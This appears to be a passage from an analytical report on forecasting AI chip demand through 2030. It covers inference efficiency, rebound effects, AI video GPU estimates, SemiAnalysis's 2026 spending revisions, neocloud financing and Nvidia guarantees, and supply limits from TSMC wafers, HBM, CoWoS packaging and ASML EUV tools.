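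Chips with the same rating in H100-equivalents can therefore differ in how much inference they deliver. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor and peak speed as the H100 but performs better at inference because it has more and faster memory, as IFP, an American policy institute, explains. The gap between peak speed and inference performance is larger in newer systems. The GB300 offers 1.5 times the arithmetic of the GB200 and costs 1.2 times as much per hour, which suggests a gain of at most 1.25-fold per dollar. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports a measured gain of up to 2.31-fold on a large DeepSeek model, mainly because the GB300's extra memory lets a rack divide the work in ways that would not fit on a GB200 rack.

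Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index is meant to correct for this by also rating memory and the links between chips. It underlies Li's figure of 4.6-fold growth in the capacity to run agents. Since 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, the average H100-equivalent could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If that rate continued for four years, it would do about 10 times as much, and a forecast for 2030 that used today's tokens per H100-equivalent would overstate the number of H100-equivalents needed by the same factor.

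One year is a weak basis for such a projection, especially a year in which buyers moved to a new generation of chips. In Epoch AI's earlier calculation for Kimi K2.6, which held the model and the length of requests fixed, inference capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, the same rate as computing power. Memory speed grew faster, at 4.1-fold a year, but the slower-growing resource eventually limits capacity.

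Nvidia reports a much larger gain for its next generation, the Vera Rubin system, with up to 30 times the output per megawatt of the GB300 on coding agents (Koparkar). That figure is the manufacturer's own measurement and the top of the range, so a forecaster should not apply it to all inference. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, has built a test that would allow a fairer comparison. It replays recorded work by coding agents and measures how many agents a system can run at once per megawatt while still responding fast enough. Even a good measure for coding agents may not suit other work, because *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the balance between arithmetic and memory varies widely among kinds of agent.

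### Whether efficiency lowers demand for chips

Each year, a given task takes less computing. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Better chips account for only a small part of that, since computing power per dollar has risen about 30% a year. Most of the rest comes from smaller models that match older, larger ones and from better methods of running models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that prices for a given level of performance are falling faster for AI than they did for any earlier transformative technology.

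If people went on using AI for the same tasks, they would soon need far fewer chips. The opposing argument is that cheaper AI leads people to use more of it, perhaps so much more that total demand for chips rises. Economists call this response the rebound effect. Which side is right depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If efficiency improves by a factor E and providers pass on the whole saving, then

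use grows by a factor of E^elasticity

chips needed change by a factor of E^(elasticity − 1)

The table applies these formulas to a tenfold improvement.

| Price elasticity | Growth in use | Chips needed, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.32× |
| 1.0 | 10× | 1.0× |
| 1.5 | 32× | 3.2× |

Efficiency lowers demand for chips if the elasticity is below 1 and raises it if the elasticity is above 1.

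A crude estimate of elasticity from recent trends could be above or below 1. Token use has grown about tenfold a year. If prices fell ninefold a year, the implied elasticity is ln 10 ÷ ln 9, or 1.05. If they fell 900-fold, it is 0.34. Neither number is reliable. Models also became more capable and gained new users, which would have increased use even at constant prices, so the calculation attributes too much of the growth to price. But many customers moved to better models instead of taking the full saving, so the prices they paid fell by less than the price of a fixed level of performance. OpenAI's GPT-4o cost four to six times less than GPT-4 did at launch, while the standard ChatGPT subscription stayed at $20 a month. Subscribers within their usage limits pay nothing for an extra question, regardless of the provider's costs.

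Better evidence would come from a provider that cut the price of an unchanged model and recorded how much more its existing customers used it. The effect of a price cut probably differs between uses. The number of searches limits how many search summaries people can use, even if summaries get cheaper, but a company that finds coding agents worthwhile can give them thousands of tasks that it would never have paid a person to do. Stewart's upper estimate is that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

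GPU rental prices rose 30% in early 2026 even as models and chips became more efficient, which is indirect evidence against the idea that efficiency has already reduced the need for chips. The rise does not show that efficiency increased demand, because coding agents also became much more useful over the same months. While chips are scarce, a saving on one task frees capacity for customers who were waiting, so chip sales stay at the level that factories can supply whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 1.5.

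If the shortage continues, Epoch AI expects prices for the largest models to rise and providers to keep those models for valuable work such as coding, while everyday users move to smaller ones. Average operations per token could then fall even as total operations grew, and a forecaster who assumed a fixed model size would miss that drop.

### A worked case: AI video

Video generation is a useful test of the method because each clip takes a lot of computing and several providers publish how many clips they generate. The work is also limited mainly by arithmetic, so a chip's peak speed is a better guide to its actual speed than it is for agents. Coignion and colleagues estimated how many GPUs the world's text-to-video services need and projected the number to 2030.

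They began by counting videos. They recorded 3.3 million public clips on the feed of OpenAI's Sora over 54 days and tracked a counter on the website of another service, HeyGen, for 90 days. These two sources gave about 133 million videos a year. Figures published by six other providers added up to 6.2 billion, including 3.8 billion from xAI's Grok Imagine. After allowing for services that publish no figures, they arrived at a central estimate of 7.2 billion videos for 2026.

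The researchers next estimated how long a GPU needs to generate each video. They measured a small open model on one H100 and scaled the results down to match the energy reported for a commercial model, Seedance 1.5. This gave 24.4 watt-hours per video, or about two minutes on an H100 at its full 700 watts. At 7.2 billion videos a year, around 28,000 GPUs would be generating video at any moment. The full estimate is 72,600 GPUs because it also includes idle time and the training of new models. Training is the weakest part of the estimate, since no provider has disclosed how much computing its training uses.

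The projections depend on the number of videos, their quality and gains in efficiency.

| Scenario | Videos, 2026 to 2030 | GPUs in 2030 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage stagnation | no growth | about 38,000 | volume, resolution and length stay at 2026 levels |
| Reference | 12.8× | about 3.2 million | volume roughly doubles each year and quality rises |
| Mass adoption | 60× | 14.9 million | volume grows two- to fourfold a year and quality rises |

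In the reference scenario, the number of GPUs grows 44-fold while the number of videos grows less than 13-fold, because clips become longer and their resolution increases. Computing time grows roughly with the square of the number of pixels and frames, and each video in 2030 takes about six times as long to generate as in 2026, even with better software and a move from the H100 to the newer B200.

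Mass adoption would mean 430 billion videos in 2030, about 50 for every person on Earth. The 14.9 million GPUs would draw 37.5 GW at peak, close to the roughly 40 GW that facilities would need to run all the AI chips sold by mid-2026. If each GPU is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, Epoch AI's figure for the closely related GB200, together they would equal some 37 million H100s. That is more than the world's stock in mid-2026, but only 3% of the stock in 2030 if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year. Coignion and colleagues present the scenario as a sensitivity test and don't estimate its probability. OpenAI's closure of Sora in 2026 shows that use of a video service can also collapse.

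The assumed gains in efficiency are more doubtful than the arithmetic. The scenarios assume that better software reduces the computing needed for a given video by only about 10% a year. Google's Veo 3 already needs about 70% less than the study's reference model, so the whole industry could make more than a decade of the assumed progress by catching up with it. Under the reference scenario, computing per video would have to fall by about 75% a year to hold emissions at their 2026 level, which the study concludes software alone cannot achieve. That would be a fourfold improvement each year, while the cost of language models at fixed performance has fallen at least ninefold a year. The fall in cost includes the effects of smaller models, cheaper chips and changes in profit margins, and video may not improve as fast, but 10% a year still looks low.

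Faster gains in efficiency would not reduce the number of GPUs proportionally, because cheaper videos would attract more use. The study discusses this rebound but leaves it out of the calculation. It uses the same efficiency path in all three scenarios and sets the number of videos separately, so halving the computing per video would nearly halve its estimate of the inference fleet in every scenario. With a price elasticity of 1, use would grow enough to keep the fleet the same size.

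## Estimating chips from revenue, budgets and credit

Market analysts usually forecast accelerator sales in money. They estimate how much AI companies will earn, how much capital spending those earnings can support, and what share of it will go to accelerators. They then divide by a price per chip to get the number of chips. This method doesn't require counting tokens or operations, and it allows for companies being able to use more chips than they can afford.

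### From revenue to chips

Suppose AI companies expect their annual revenue to rise by $200 billion next year and plan to spend half of the increase on computing.

1. New computing budget: $200 billion × 50% = $100 billion a year.
2. Capital it can repay: if electricity, interest and other running costs take 30%, $70 billion a year is left, which repays $350 billion over five years.
3. Spending on accelerators: $350 billion × 50% = $175 billion.
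4. Chips: $175 billion ÷ $35,000 = 5 million.

The 50% in step 3 is close to what SemiAnalysis's forecasts have implied. In July, Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) forecast in SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that capital spending on AI, including networking, storage and data centres, would be well over $2 trillion in 2028. Until November, SemiAnalysis expected accelerators alone to account for just over $1 trillion that year.

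The calculation starts with the increase in revenue because companies buy most of their chips to add to their existing stock. Chip sales can therefore fall while AI revenue is growing. If revenue rises by $150 billion instead of $200 billion, for example, AI companies buy 3.75 million chips, a quarter fewer.

A lower spending forecast can mean fewer chips, cheaper chips or both. If the price per chip falls from $35,000 to $28,000, $175 billion buys 6.25 million chips instead of 5 million. If buyers still want only 5 million, spending falls to $140 billion.

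SemiAnalysis sells a separate model for each part of this calculation. According to the firm's *The AI buildout, quantified*, one converts AI revenue into future accelerator demand for each group of buyers. The firm checks its models, including one that counts factory orders, against one another.

### SemiAnalysis's November 2026 revision

On 13 November 2026, SemiAnalysis sharply cut a forecast of accelerator spending that it had published 11 days earlier. The yearly figures below come mainly from a newsletter's summary of the revision, *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026). Spending here means the number of chips shipped multiplied by their average price.

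| Year | Accelerator spending | Growth on a year earlier | Change from previous forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $392 billion | – | almost none |
| 2027 | $627 billion | 60% | −19% |
| 2028 | $758 billion | 21% | −28% |
| 2029 | $796 billion | 5% | −41% |
| 2030 | $923 billion | 16% | −40% |

The main reason was slower revenue growth at the leading AI developers. Analysts track this through net new annual recurring revenue, the quarterly increase in a company's subscriptions and other regular income, expressed as a yearly rate. The developers added $35 billion in the second quarter and $33 billion in the third. That drop of about 6% is much smaller than the 28% cut in spending, but the earlier forecast presumably assumed the additions would grow. SemiAnalysis reduced its estimate of future chip purchases until the developers' revenue could cover the cost of computing.

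The second factor was tighter finance, as lenders and shareholders had become more cautious, especially about projects not backed by a large cloud company. SemiAnalysis was still more optimistic about the developers' revenue than most analysts, but it reasoned that projects can raise money only if the wider market shares that optimism. So its forecast of chip sales depends partly on what investors believe about AI revenue, even where SemiAnalysis thinks they are wrong.

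The third reason mattered less. SemiAnalysis expected the outcome of the American midterm elections to delay 5.8 GW of data centre capacity that was due to open between mid-2027 and mid-2028. That is about a ninth of the 50.5 GW of AI computing it then expected buyers outside China to install in 2028.

Much of the cut came from lower expected prices. For 2030, SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of spending by 40%, but lowered the total area of silicon in the chips by only 15% and the amount of high-bandwidth memory by 12%. Forecast spending per unit of silicon therefore fell by 29% (0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71). By this measure, price accounts for about two-thirds of the cut and volume for a third. Volume matters more in 2028, because the forecast for memory fell by 30%, slightly more than the forecast for spending.

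The revised forecast also has silicon area growing 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029, while spending grows 21% and 5%. Spending per unit of area therefore falls by a third each year, which 456X Semi-AI attributes to cheaper memory and lower profit margins at Nvidia. An analyst who divided 2029 spending by 2027 prices would estimate less than half of the silicon that SemiAnalysis expects.

The assumed price matters just as much when converting the 2030 figure into computing power. If sales in 2026 come to about 33 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's growth rate suggests, $392 billion is roughly $12,000 each. If computing power per dollar keeps rising 30% a year, $923 billion would buy about 220 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If it doubles every year, the same money would buy 1.2 billion, close to what sales would reach if they kept growing 2.5-fold a year. A forecast that spending growth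 will slow is therefore compatible with continued rapid growth in computing power, provided that prices fall fast enough.

The cuts also differed by supplier, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of Nvidia's accelerator revenue by 22% for 2027, 39% for 2028, 56% for 2029 and 66% for 2030. It cut its forecast of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue by only 11% over 2026 to 2030, because cheaper memory would lower the price of the chips, and did not change the number of chips it expected. It also kept its forecast for Amazon's Trainium in 2027 and 2028.

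Part of this difference comes from financing. Nvidia sells a larger share of its chips to small cloud companies, which had found it harder to borrow and to complete their projects. Broadcom can guarantee its customers' loans for land, power, buildings and systems. A forecaster who applied the 28% cut equally to every supplier would therefore overestimate Nvidia's sales and underestimate Amazon's.

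SemiAnalysis revised its forecast again in December, lowering its estimates for 2028 to $590 billion of accelerator spending and 38 GW of new AI computing capacity, according to the Chinese news report 金融界's *SemiAnalysis大幅下调2028年AI算力需求预测* (2026). It raised its 2027 spending forecast from November's $627 billion to $726 billion, so it now expected spending to fall by 19% in 2028 instead of rising by 21%. It warned that it might also lower its forecasts for 2029 and 2030 unless revenue growth recovered.

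SemiAnalysis now expected AI developers to add only $20 billion to $25 billion of annual recurring revenue in the fourth quarter. Customers were using more tokens, but falling prices held back revenue, and the market for AI coding tools was becoming saturated. The growth in token use would have raised a forecast based on workloads, but SemiAnalysis based its forecast on revenue and lowered it.

OpenAI accounted for 6 GW of the 12.5 GW cut. SemiAnalysis thought OpenAI might have trouble meeting its debts by 2028 and could become a net seller of computing, although a much stronger model could improve its position. OpenAI's reduction included 1 GW of Trainium chips and 1 GW of TPUs, so Amazon and Google were less protected than in November. SemiAnalysis left its forecast for Anthropic unchanged because the company had raised money on the stock market and could fund research from its profits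 on inference.

### Spending plans and borrowed money

Large buyers' budgets are better evidence for the next year or two than for 2030, because companies can still change most of their later plans. In mid-November, analysts' average forecast for capital spending in 2028 was about $1.6 trillion, according to a tracker by the research firm Bernstein that 456X Semi-AI cites. If half of that went to accelerators, spending on them would be $800 billion, about a third more than SemiAnalysis expected by December. SemiAnalysis reported that Meta alone might cut its 2028 capital spending by nearly 40%.

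Announced projects are no more certain. In July, Anthropic agreed to install up to 2 GW of AMD's newest GPUs, and OpenAI planned to start using the same systems in the last quarter of 2026, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026). The 2 GW is a maximum and doesn't commit Anthropic to a particular number of chips. In August, SemiAnalysis argued that SpaceX's plan for 10 GW in 2027 was realistic. By December, it thought a surplus of computing capacity could lower rental prices and lead large customers, including SpaceX, to scale back.

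Until recently, the largest cloud companies paid for most AI data centres out of their own cash flow. Oracle, Meta and then Google have since begun to borrow. Nishball and colleagues projected in July that AI debt would grow from hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025 to about $7.1 trillion by 2029. They put total AI capital spending from 2024 to 2029 at $11.1 trillion. Those totals predate SemiAnalysis's cuts and are now probably too high, but if companies borrow on anything like that scale, lenders would strongly influence how many chips they buy.

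The smaller cloud companies, often called neoclouds, depend most on credit. They buy accelerators and rent them to AI developers and other businesses. Lenders usually want a contract, most often for five years, in which a large company with a good credit rating promises to pay for the computing even if it goes unused. A neocloud that rents to start-ups for a few months at a time may be unable to borrow even if it has plenty of customers.

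The interest rate on a loan also depends on who backs the contract. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, paid 5.9% on part of a loan that Meta backed, while its ordinary five-year bonds yielded about 10%. In SemiAnalysis's model, raising the cost of borrowing from 5.6% to 10% cuts a neocloud's pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%.

Lenders set the size of a loan by comparing the project's expected cash with its debt payments. Banks typically want at least $1.30 of cash for every $1.00 of interest and repayments, which usually allows a loan of 70% to 80% of the hardware's value. If expected cash falls by 20%, the largest debt payment that meets this test also falls by 20%. The neocloud then has to put in more of its own money or buy fewer chips. Slower growth in AI revenue can therefore reduce chip sales by limiting credit, even before any data centre stands empty.

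Nvidia has begun to guarantee neoclouds' rental income so that they can borrow more easily. In one of SemiAnalysis's examples, a neocloud rents out a GB300 for $6.75 an hour and Nvidia guarantees $3.68. The neocloud keeps the guaranteed amount plus 60% of the remaining $3.07, or $5.52 in total, and Nvidia takes $1.23. If the neocloud has no customers, Nvidia itself rents the chip at the guaranteed price. The neocloud then makes little or no profit but can still repay its lenders.

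The first announced guarantee, for up to 40,000 GB300s at the Australian company SharonAI, is worth $4.88 billion over six years. That is about $2.33 per chip per hour, compared with a market price of around $4.00 for a six-year contract.

These guarantees make demand harder to measure because Nvidia can book a sale before anyone has agreed to use the chip. They may make it possible to serve real demand from start-ups that could not get long contracts. In July, neoclouds were so short of capacity that some asked customers to pay for a whole contract in advance. But if too few customers appear, the sales will have reflected Nvidia's willingness to take risk rather than demand for computing.

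Nvidia has also signed preliminary agreements with BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and four other investment firms to raise more than $500 billion of outside money over time. SiliconANGLE cautions that this money is neither Nvidia revenue nor a commitment to particular projects, and that capital from independent investors does not amount to independent demand. Adding the $500 billion to buyers' budgets would probably count some purchases twice, because much of the money would pay for chips already included in those budgets.

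Credit can also shrink quickly. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has warned that "disappointment in returns could trigger a sudden pullback in financing" (quoted in *The AI Industry Is Losing*, on Where's Your Ed At, a blog critical of the industry). Borrowers throughout the supply chain could then struggle to repay their debts.

### Market forecasts built from suppliers' sales

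Some analysts project suppliers' revenue forward. S&P Global interviewed 163 vendors, combined their answers with its own company models and other analysts' estimates, and checked the result against surveys of users. Its *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) puts the market at $337 billion in 2025 and $1.2 trillion in 2030, growth of 28% a year.

| Use | 2025 | 2030 | Share in 2030 |
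|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | $101 billion | $532 billion | 46% |
| Training and fine-tuning | $127 billion | $336 billion | 29% |
| Preparing data | $109 billion | $295 billion | 25% |

S&P Global expects inference to overtake training in 2027 and to reach 61% of spending, excluding data preparation, in 2030. AMD has put inference at 60% of AI computing already. S&P Global is measuring spending and AMD computing power, but their disagreement over whether inference has already overtaken training also shows how uncertain even the present split is.

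S&P Global's $1.2 trillion covers more than accelerators. It includes $72 billion of software and $145 billion of rented computing, which may count some chips twice. The remaining $946 billion covers all hardware, including ordinary processors, storage and networking. SemiAnalysis's $923 billion for 2030 is close to that hardware figure but covers only accelerators, so it implies considerably more spending on hardware overall.

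In May 2026, S&P Global raised its five-year forecast by 25%, partly because suppliers had beaten their own predictions and AI companies had raised more money than expected. Six months later, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast because of weaker revenue growth and tighter financing. Customers order chips and sign contracts well in advance, so suppliers' sales can stay strong for some time after customers' revenue growth slows. A forecast based on supplier data may therefore be slow to reflect a downturn.

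Chip makers publish forecasts of their own, usually as a "total addressable market". This is the amount that all customers could spend on a type of product, whichever company supplies it. In July 2026, AMD (2026) put the market for data centre accelerators at about $1.4 trillion in 2030, after annual growth of more than 45%. Working backwards at exactly 45% gives the size of the market in 2025:

$1.4 trillion ÷ 1.45⁵ = $1.4 trillion ÷ 6.41 = $218 billion

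AMD's own chart starts from about $200 billion, which requires growth of nearly 48% a year. The two versions are consistent because AMD rounded its figures and said "more than" 45%.

To support the forecast, AMD reported that monthly token consumption had risen 158-fold in two years and cited the fivefold annual growth in training. But its presentation includes no calculation linking these trends to $1.4 trillion, and no forecast of chip prices or numbers. At the B200's price of $30,000 to $40,000, $1.4 trillion would buy 35 million to 47 million accelerators, or twice as many if prices fell by half.

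It is also unclear what AMD counts as an accelerator. S&P Global (2026) describes the $1.4 trillion as the market for accelerators and systems. If AMD included the rest of each system, the $1.4 trillion would correspond to fewer accelerators.

AMD has an interest in a high forecast because it is asking investors to value the company on its share of this market. It had already raised its forecast from $500 billion for 2028, according to Futurum's *AMD Advancing AI 2026*. In *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy*, the research firm TBR regards $1.4 trillion as a best-case scenario. But AMD's figure was not unusually high when the company published it, since SemiAnalysis was forecasting about $1.5 trillion for the same year until 13 November. After SemiAnalysis cut its forecast on that date, AMD's was about 50% higher.

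The two forecasts also differ in how fast spending grows before 2030. Steady growth of 45% a year from $218 billion would give $317 billion in 2026, well below SemiAnalysis's $392 billion. But if spending were only $590 billion in 2028, as SemiAnalysis expected by December, it would have to grow 54% a year to reach $1.4 trillion in 2030.

### Whether AI revenue can repay the spending

Analysts can test a spending forecast by working out how much AI revenue would be needed to pay for it. SemiAnalysis's November figures add up to about $3.5 trillion of accelerators from 2026 to 2030. Networking, buildings and power equipment would cost another $3.5 trillion if accelerators make up half of capital spending.

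1. Accelerators: $3.5 trillion spread over five years of use = $700 billion a year.
2. Other equipment and buildings: $3.5 trillion spread over ten years on average = $350 billion a year.
3. Total cost of capital equipment: $1.05 trillion a year.
4. Revenue needed: if half of revenue is left to cover this cost after electricity, staff, interest and profit, $1.05 trillion ÷ 50% = $2.1 trillion a year.

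The required revenue rises to $3 trillion if accelerators last only three years, and falls to $1.5 trillion if 70% of revenue is available to pay for equipment. Companies would also have to pay interest. At 5.9%, the $7.1 trillion of debt that Nishball and colleagues projected for 2029 would cost over $400 billion a year before any repayment.

If the leading developers kept adding $33 billion of annual revenue every quarter, as they have recently, their annual revenue would rise by about $560 billion from late 2026 to the end of 2030. To add $2.1 trillion, they would have to increase the quarterly addition by about 15% each quarter, to some $300 billion by the end of 2030.

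Those who think the spending is affordable reply that revenue has grown fast enough to justify the purchases made so far. Annual revenue rose by $35 billion in a single quarter, a large increase for such a young industry, and SemiAnalysis still sees many profitable uses for AI. Accelerators also bring returns beyond the developers' sales. Meta and Google use them to choose posts and advertisements, and other companies use them to cut costs, benefits that may never appear as AI revenue. The revenue also doesn't all have to arrive by 2030, because a chip bought that year can earn money for several more years.

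A rough calculation for 2026 gives this reply some support. Accelerator spending of $392 billion implies total capital spending of about $780 billion. If half of that serves the leading developers, in line with their share of the chips operating at the end of 2025, their part is about $390 billion. At the pace of the second and third quarters, their annual revenue would grow by about $136 billion in a year. If half of that increase went towards the equipment each year, they would repay the $390 billion in a little under six years, somewhat longer than the typical five-year contract. If their annual revenue instead grew by $20 billion to $25 billion a quarter, as SemiAnalysis expected for the end of 2026, repayment would take eight to ten years.

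## Estimating chips from factory capacity

Factory capacity, as well as budgets, limits how many accelerators companies can buy. An analyst can forecast from capacity by estimating how much of each scarce input suppliers will produce and how much of it goes into one accelerator. The method works best for the next two or three years. New chip factories take at least two years to build, so any that will be producing in 2028 must already be under construction.

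### From wafer to accelerator

A chip factory, or fab, prints the processor's circuits on a silicon wafer, a disc 12 inches across. Memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking chips of DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Nearly all high-end accelerators use TSMC's version of this step, CoWoS. To print their finest patterns, processor and memory fabs both need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

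Some stages can expand faster than others. The table takes the timing of each stage from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components, and most of the building times from *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel. The time ASML needs to build one tool comes from The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*.

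| Stage | Main suppliers | When an accelerator uses it | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC, with about 90% of leading-edge capacity | about 10 weeks before sale | two to three years for a new fab |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 8 weeks before sale | about two years for a new fab |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with some work at ASE, Amkor and Intel | about 8 weeks before sale | TSMC's capacity nearly doubled during 2025 |
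| EUV tools | ASML | while fabs make the logic and memory wafers | 15 to 22 weeks to build a tool, then many months to install it |

An accelerator needs every one of these inputs, so the scarcest one sets the output:

accelerators = the smallest number that logic wafers, HBM or packaging allows

Suppose a year's supply of logic wafers is enough for 20 million accelerators, packaging capacity is enough for 15 million, and memory is enough for 12 million. The industry can then make 12 million. Expanding packaging capacity by half would not raise output, and expanding the memory supply by half, to enough for 18 million, would raise it only to 15 million, because packaging would become the limit. A forecast that applies one input's growth rate to accelerators will be wrong whenever a different input is scarcer.

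### Who uses the capacity

Epoch AI estimated that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers. Advanced logic here means the 3- to 5-nanometre generations of manufacturing, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

TSMC doesn't publish its wafer output, so Epoch AI estimates it from revenue. The calculation for 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025 is as follows.

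1. TSMC's output: $8.01 billion of revenue ÷ $20,000 per wafer = 400,000 wafers.
2. World output: 400,000 ÷ 90% = about 445,000 wafers.
3. Wafers used for AI: accelerators made × wafers per accelerator, allowing for faulty chips.
4. AI's share: step 3 ÷ step 2.

SemiAnalysis separately estimates TSMC's 2025 total at about 1.19 million 3-nanometre wafers. Epoch AI's estimates add up to 1.28 million, 8% more, possibly because the true average price per wafer was above $20,000.

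The shares also depend on timing, because chips are packaged eight weeks before they are sold. CoWoS capacity grew from roughly 37,500 wafers a month to 70,000 during 2025, so capacity was lower when a chip was packaged than when it was sold. Comparing 2025 chip sales with 2025 capacity would therefore overstate the available packaging by about 10%.

AI chip designers' large share of HBM supply doesn't by itself prove a shortage, because Epoch AI measures supply by sales and almost nobody outside AI buys HBM. Their share would be large even if the memory makers had spare capacity. Better evidence of a shortage is that all three HBM makers have effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), and that customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV tools.

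Smartphones, PCs and networking equipment were using most of the logic wafers outside the designers' 12% share, so that figure doesn't mean the designers could have made eight times as many chips. An AI company could still outbid a phone maker for existing wafers, whereas more HBM or CoWoS usually required new capacity.

### How the shortage moved

Packaging was the most constrained stage of production in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded capacity so quickly that the designers' share fell to 80–85%, according to a later Epoch AI estimate.

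Memory became scarce next, as the designers moved to chips that hold much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200. The designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM made up about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. The shortage would have come sooner if the United States had not barred HBM sales to China, which had been a major buyer. Epoch AI expects memory to stay short through 2027.

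More memory per chip also means HBM output can grow much faster than the number of accelerators. If memory makers double their output while each accelerator needs 50% more memory, the number of accelerators rises by only a third.

Logic wafers have become a third constraint. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive said the company's advanced capacity was about three times short, although he didn't say which processes he meant (Tom's Hardware, 2025). In 2026 the main accelerator families are all moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, forecast that AI would take just under 60% of that process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures are much higher than Epoch AI's 12%, partly because they leave out the older 5-nanometre lines and include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers.

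TSMC can't install more machines because it has run out of cleanroom space. Its capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Chiam and colleagues thought it wouldn't fully meet demand for another two years. The memory makers waited even longer to expand. They lost money in 2023 and built no new fabs for several years, and Patel doesn't expect significant new memory fabs until late 2027 or 2028.

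Until then, most extra capacity has to come from other products. Chiam and colleagues calculated that moving a quarter of the 437,000 3-nanometre wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 to AI would yield about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7s. Memory capacity is harder to shift. If sales of consumer devices fell by a quarter, the DRAM saved would equal nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand in bits, but the same wafers would meet only about 20% to 27% of that demand because HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit. Memory makers also had less reason to switch, because ordinary DRAM had become about as profitable as HBM.

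The energy data firm Enverus still ranked packaging first among near-term constraints in June 2026, according to *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026). Chiam and colleagues' account, in which packaging is no longer the main limit, is more convincing because it explains why TSMC held back on extra packaging lines, which would have stood idle without wafers to fill them. Chip designers can also send packaging work to other firms, but they have few alternatives to TSMC for leading-edge wafers.

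### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, published in April 2025, shows how to turn these constraints into a number of chips. It splits growth in computing power into two parts:

growth in computing power = growth in performance per unit of silicon × growth in silicon produced = 1.35 × 1.65 = about 2.25 a year

The first factor continues a historical trend, which Dean checked against Nvidia's plans. He expected a Rubin GPU to perform about six times as many operations per second as an H100 while using 2.4 times as much silicon. Performance per unit of silicon would therefore rise 2.5-fold in three years, or about 1.35-fold a year.

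For the second factor, Dean looked for the scarcest input. He expected packaging and HBM capacity to double each year, but thought newer designs would be harder to make and reduce the gain by a factor of about 1.2. That left each growing about 1.65-fold a year. Logic wafers seemed plentiful, since AI had used at most 3% of TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre output in 2023.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
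|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon produced, in H100-sized chips | 5.5 million | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| Performance per unit of silicon (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Computing power produced, in H100-equivalents | 5 million | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
| Stock at the end of the year, in H100-equivalents | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |

The third row is the product of the first two, with some rounding. Adding up each year's production gives a stock of about 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, and by mid-2026 the actual stock was roughly on that path. Production in 2027 supplies 60 million of the 100 million. If silicon production grew by only 25% that year, to 20 million H100-sized chips, the stock at the end of 2027 would be about 88 million.

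The first row measures silicon area, not the number of accelerators. If every chip made in 2027 were a Rubin, which has 2.4 times the silicon of an H100, the silicon for 25 million H100-sized chips would make only about 10 million accelerators.

The assumption about logic wafers has held up less well than the rest of the method. Dean calculated that AI would need no more than about 40% of TSMC's combined 3- and 5-nanometre capacity by 2027, even if chip production doubled every year. The combined figure understates the pressure on the 3-nanometre lines, because accelerators have converged on them while much of the other capacity serves older designs. Dean did expect wafers to become the limit after 2027, slowing production growth to around 1.25-fold a year.

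### The EUV ceiling

For 2030, Patel looked one step further up the supply chain, at EUV tools. Companies can build new fabs by then, but every leading-edge fab needs these tools, and ASML can raise its output of them only slowly. He estimated how many gigawatts of AI data centres the world's EUV tools could supply with new chips each year.

The unit of work is a pass, in which a tool exposes one layer of a whole wafer. Patel started with the number of wafers needed to make Nvidia's Rubin chips for each gigawatt of data centre capacity.

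1. Passes for 3-nanometre wafers: 55,000 wafers × 20 passes = 1.1 million.
2. Total passes: another 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. Passes per tool: 75 wafers an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% uptime = about 590,000 a year.
4. Tools per gigawatt: 2 million ÷ 590,000 = 3.4, which Patel rounds to 3.5.
5. Tools in 2030: 250 to 300 already in use, plus 70 made in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a rising number up to 100 in 2030 = about 700.
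6. Ceiling: 700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 GW a year.

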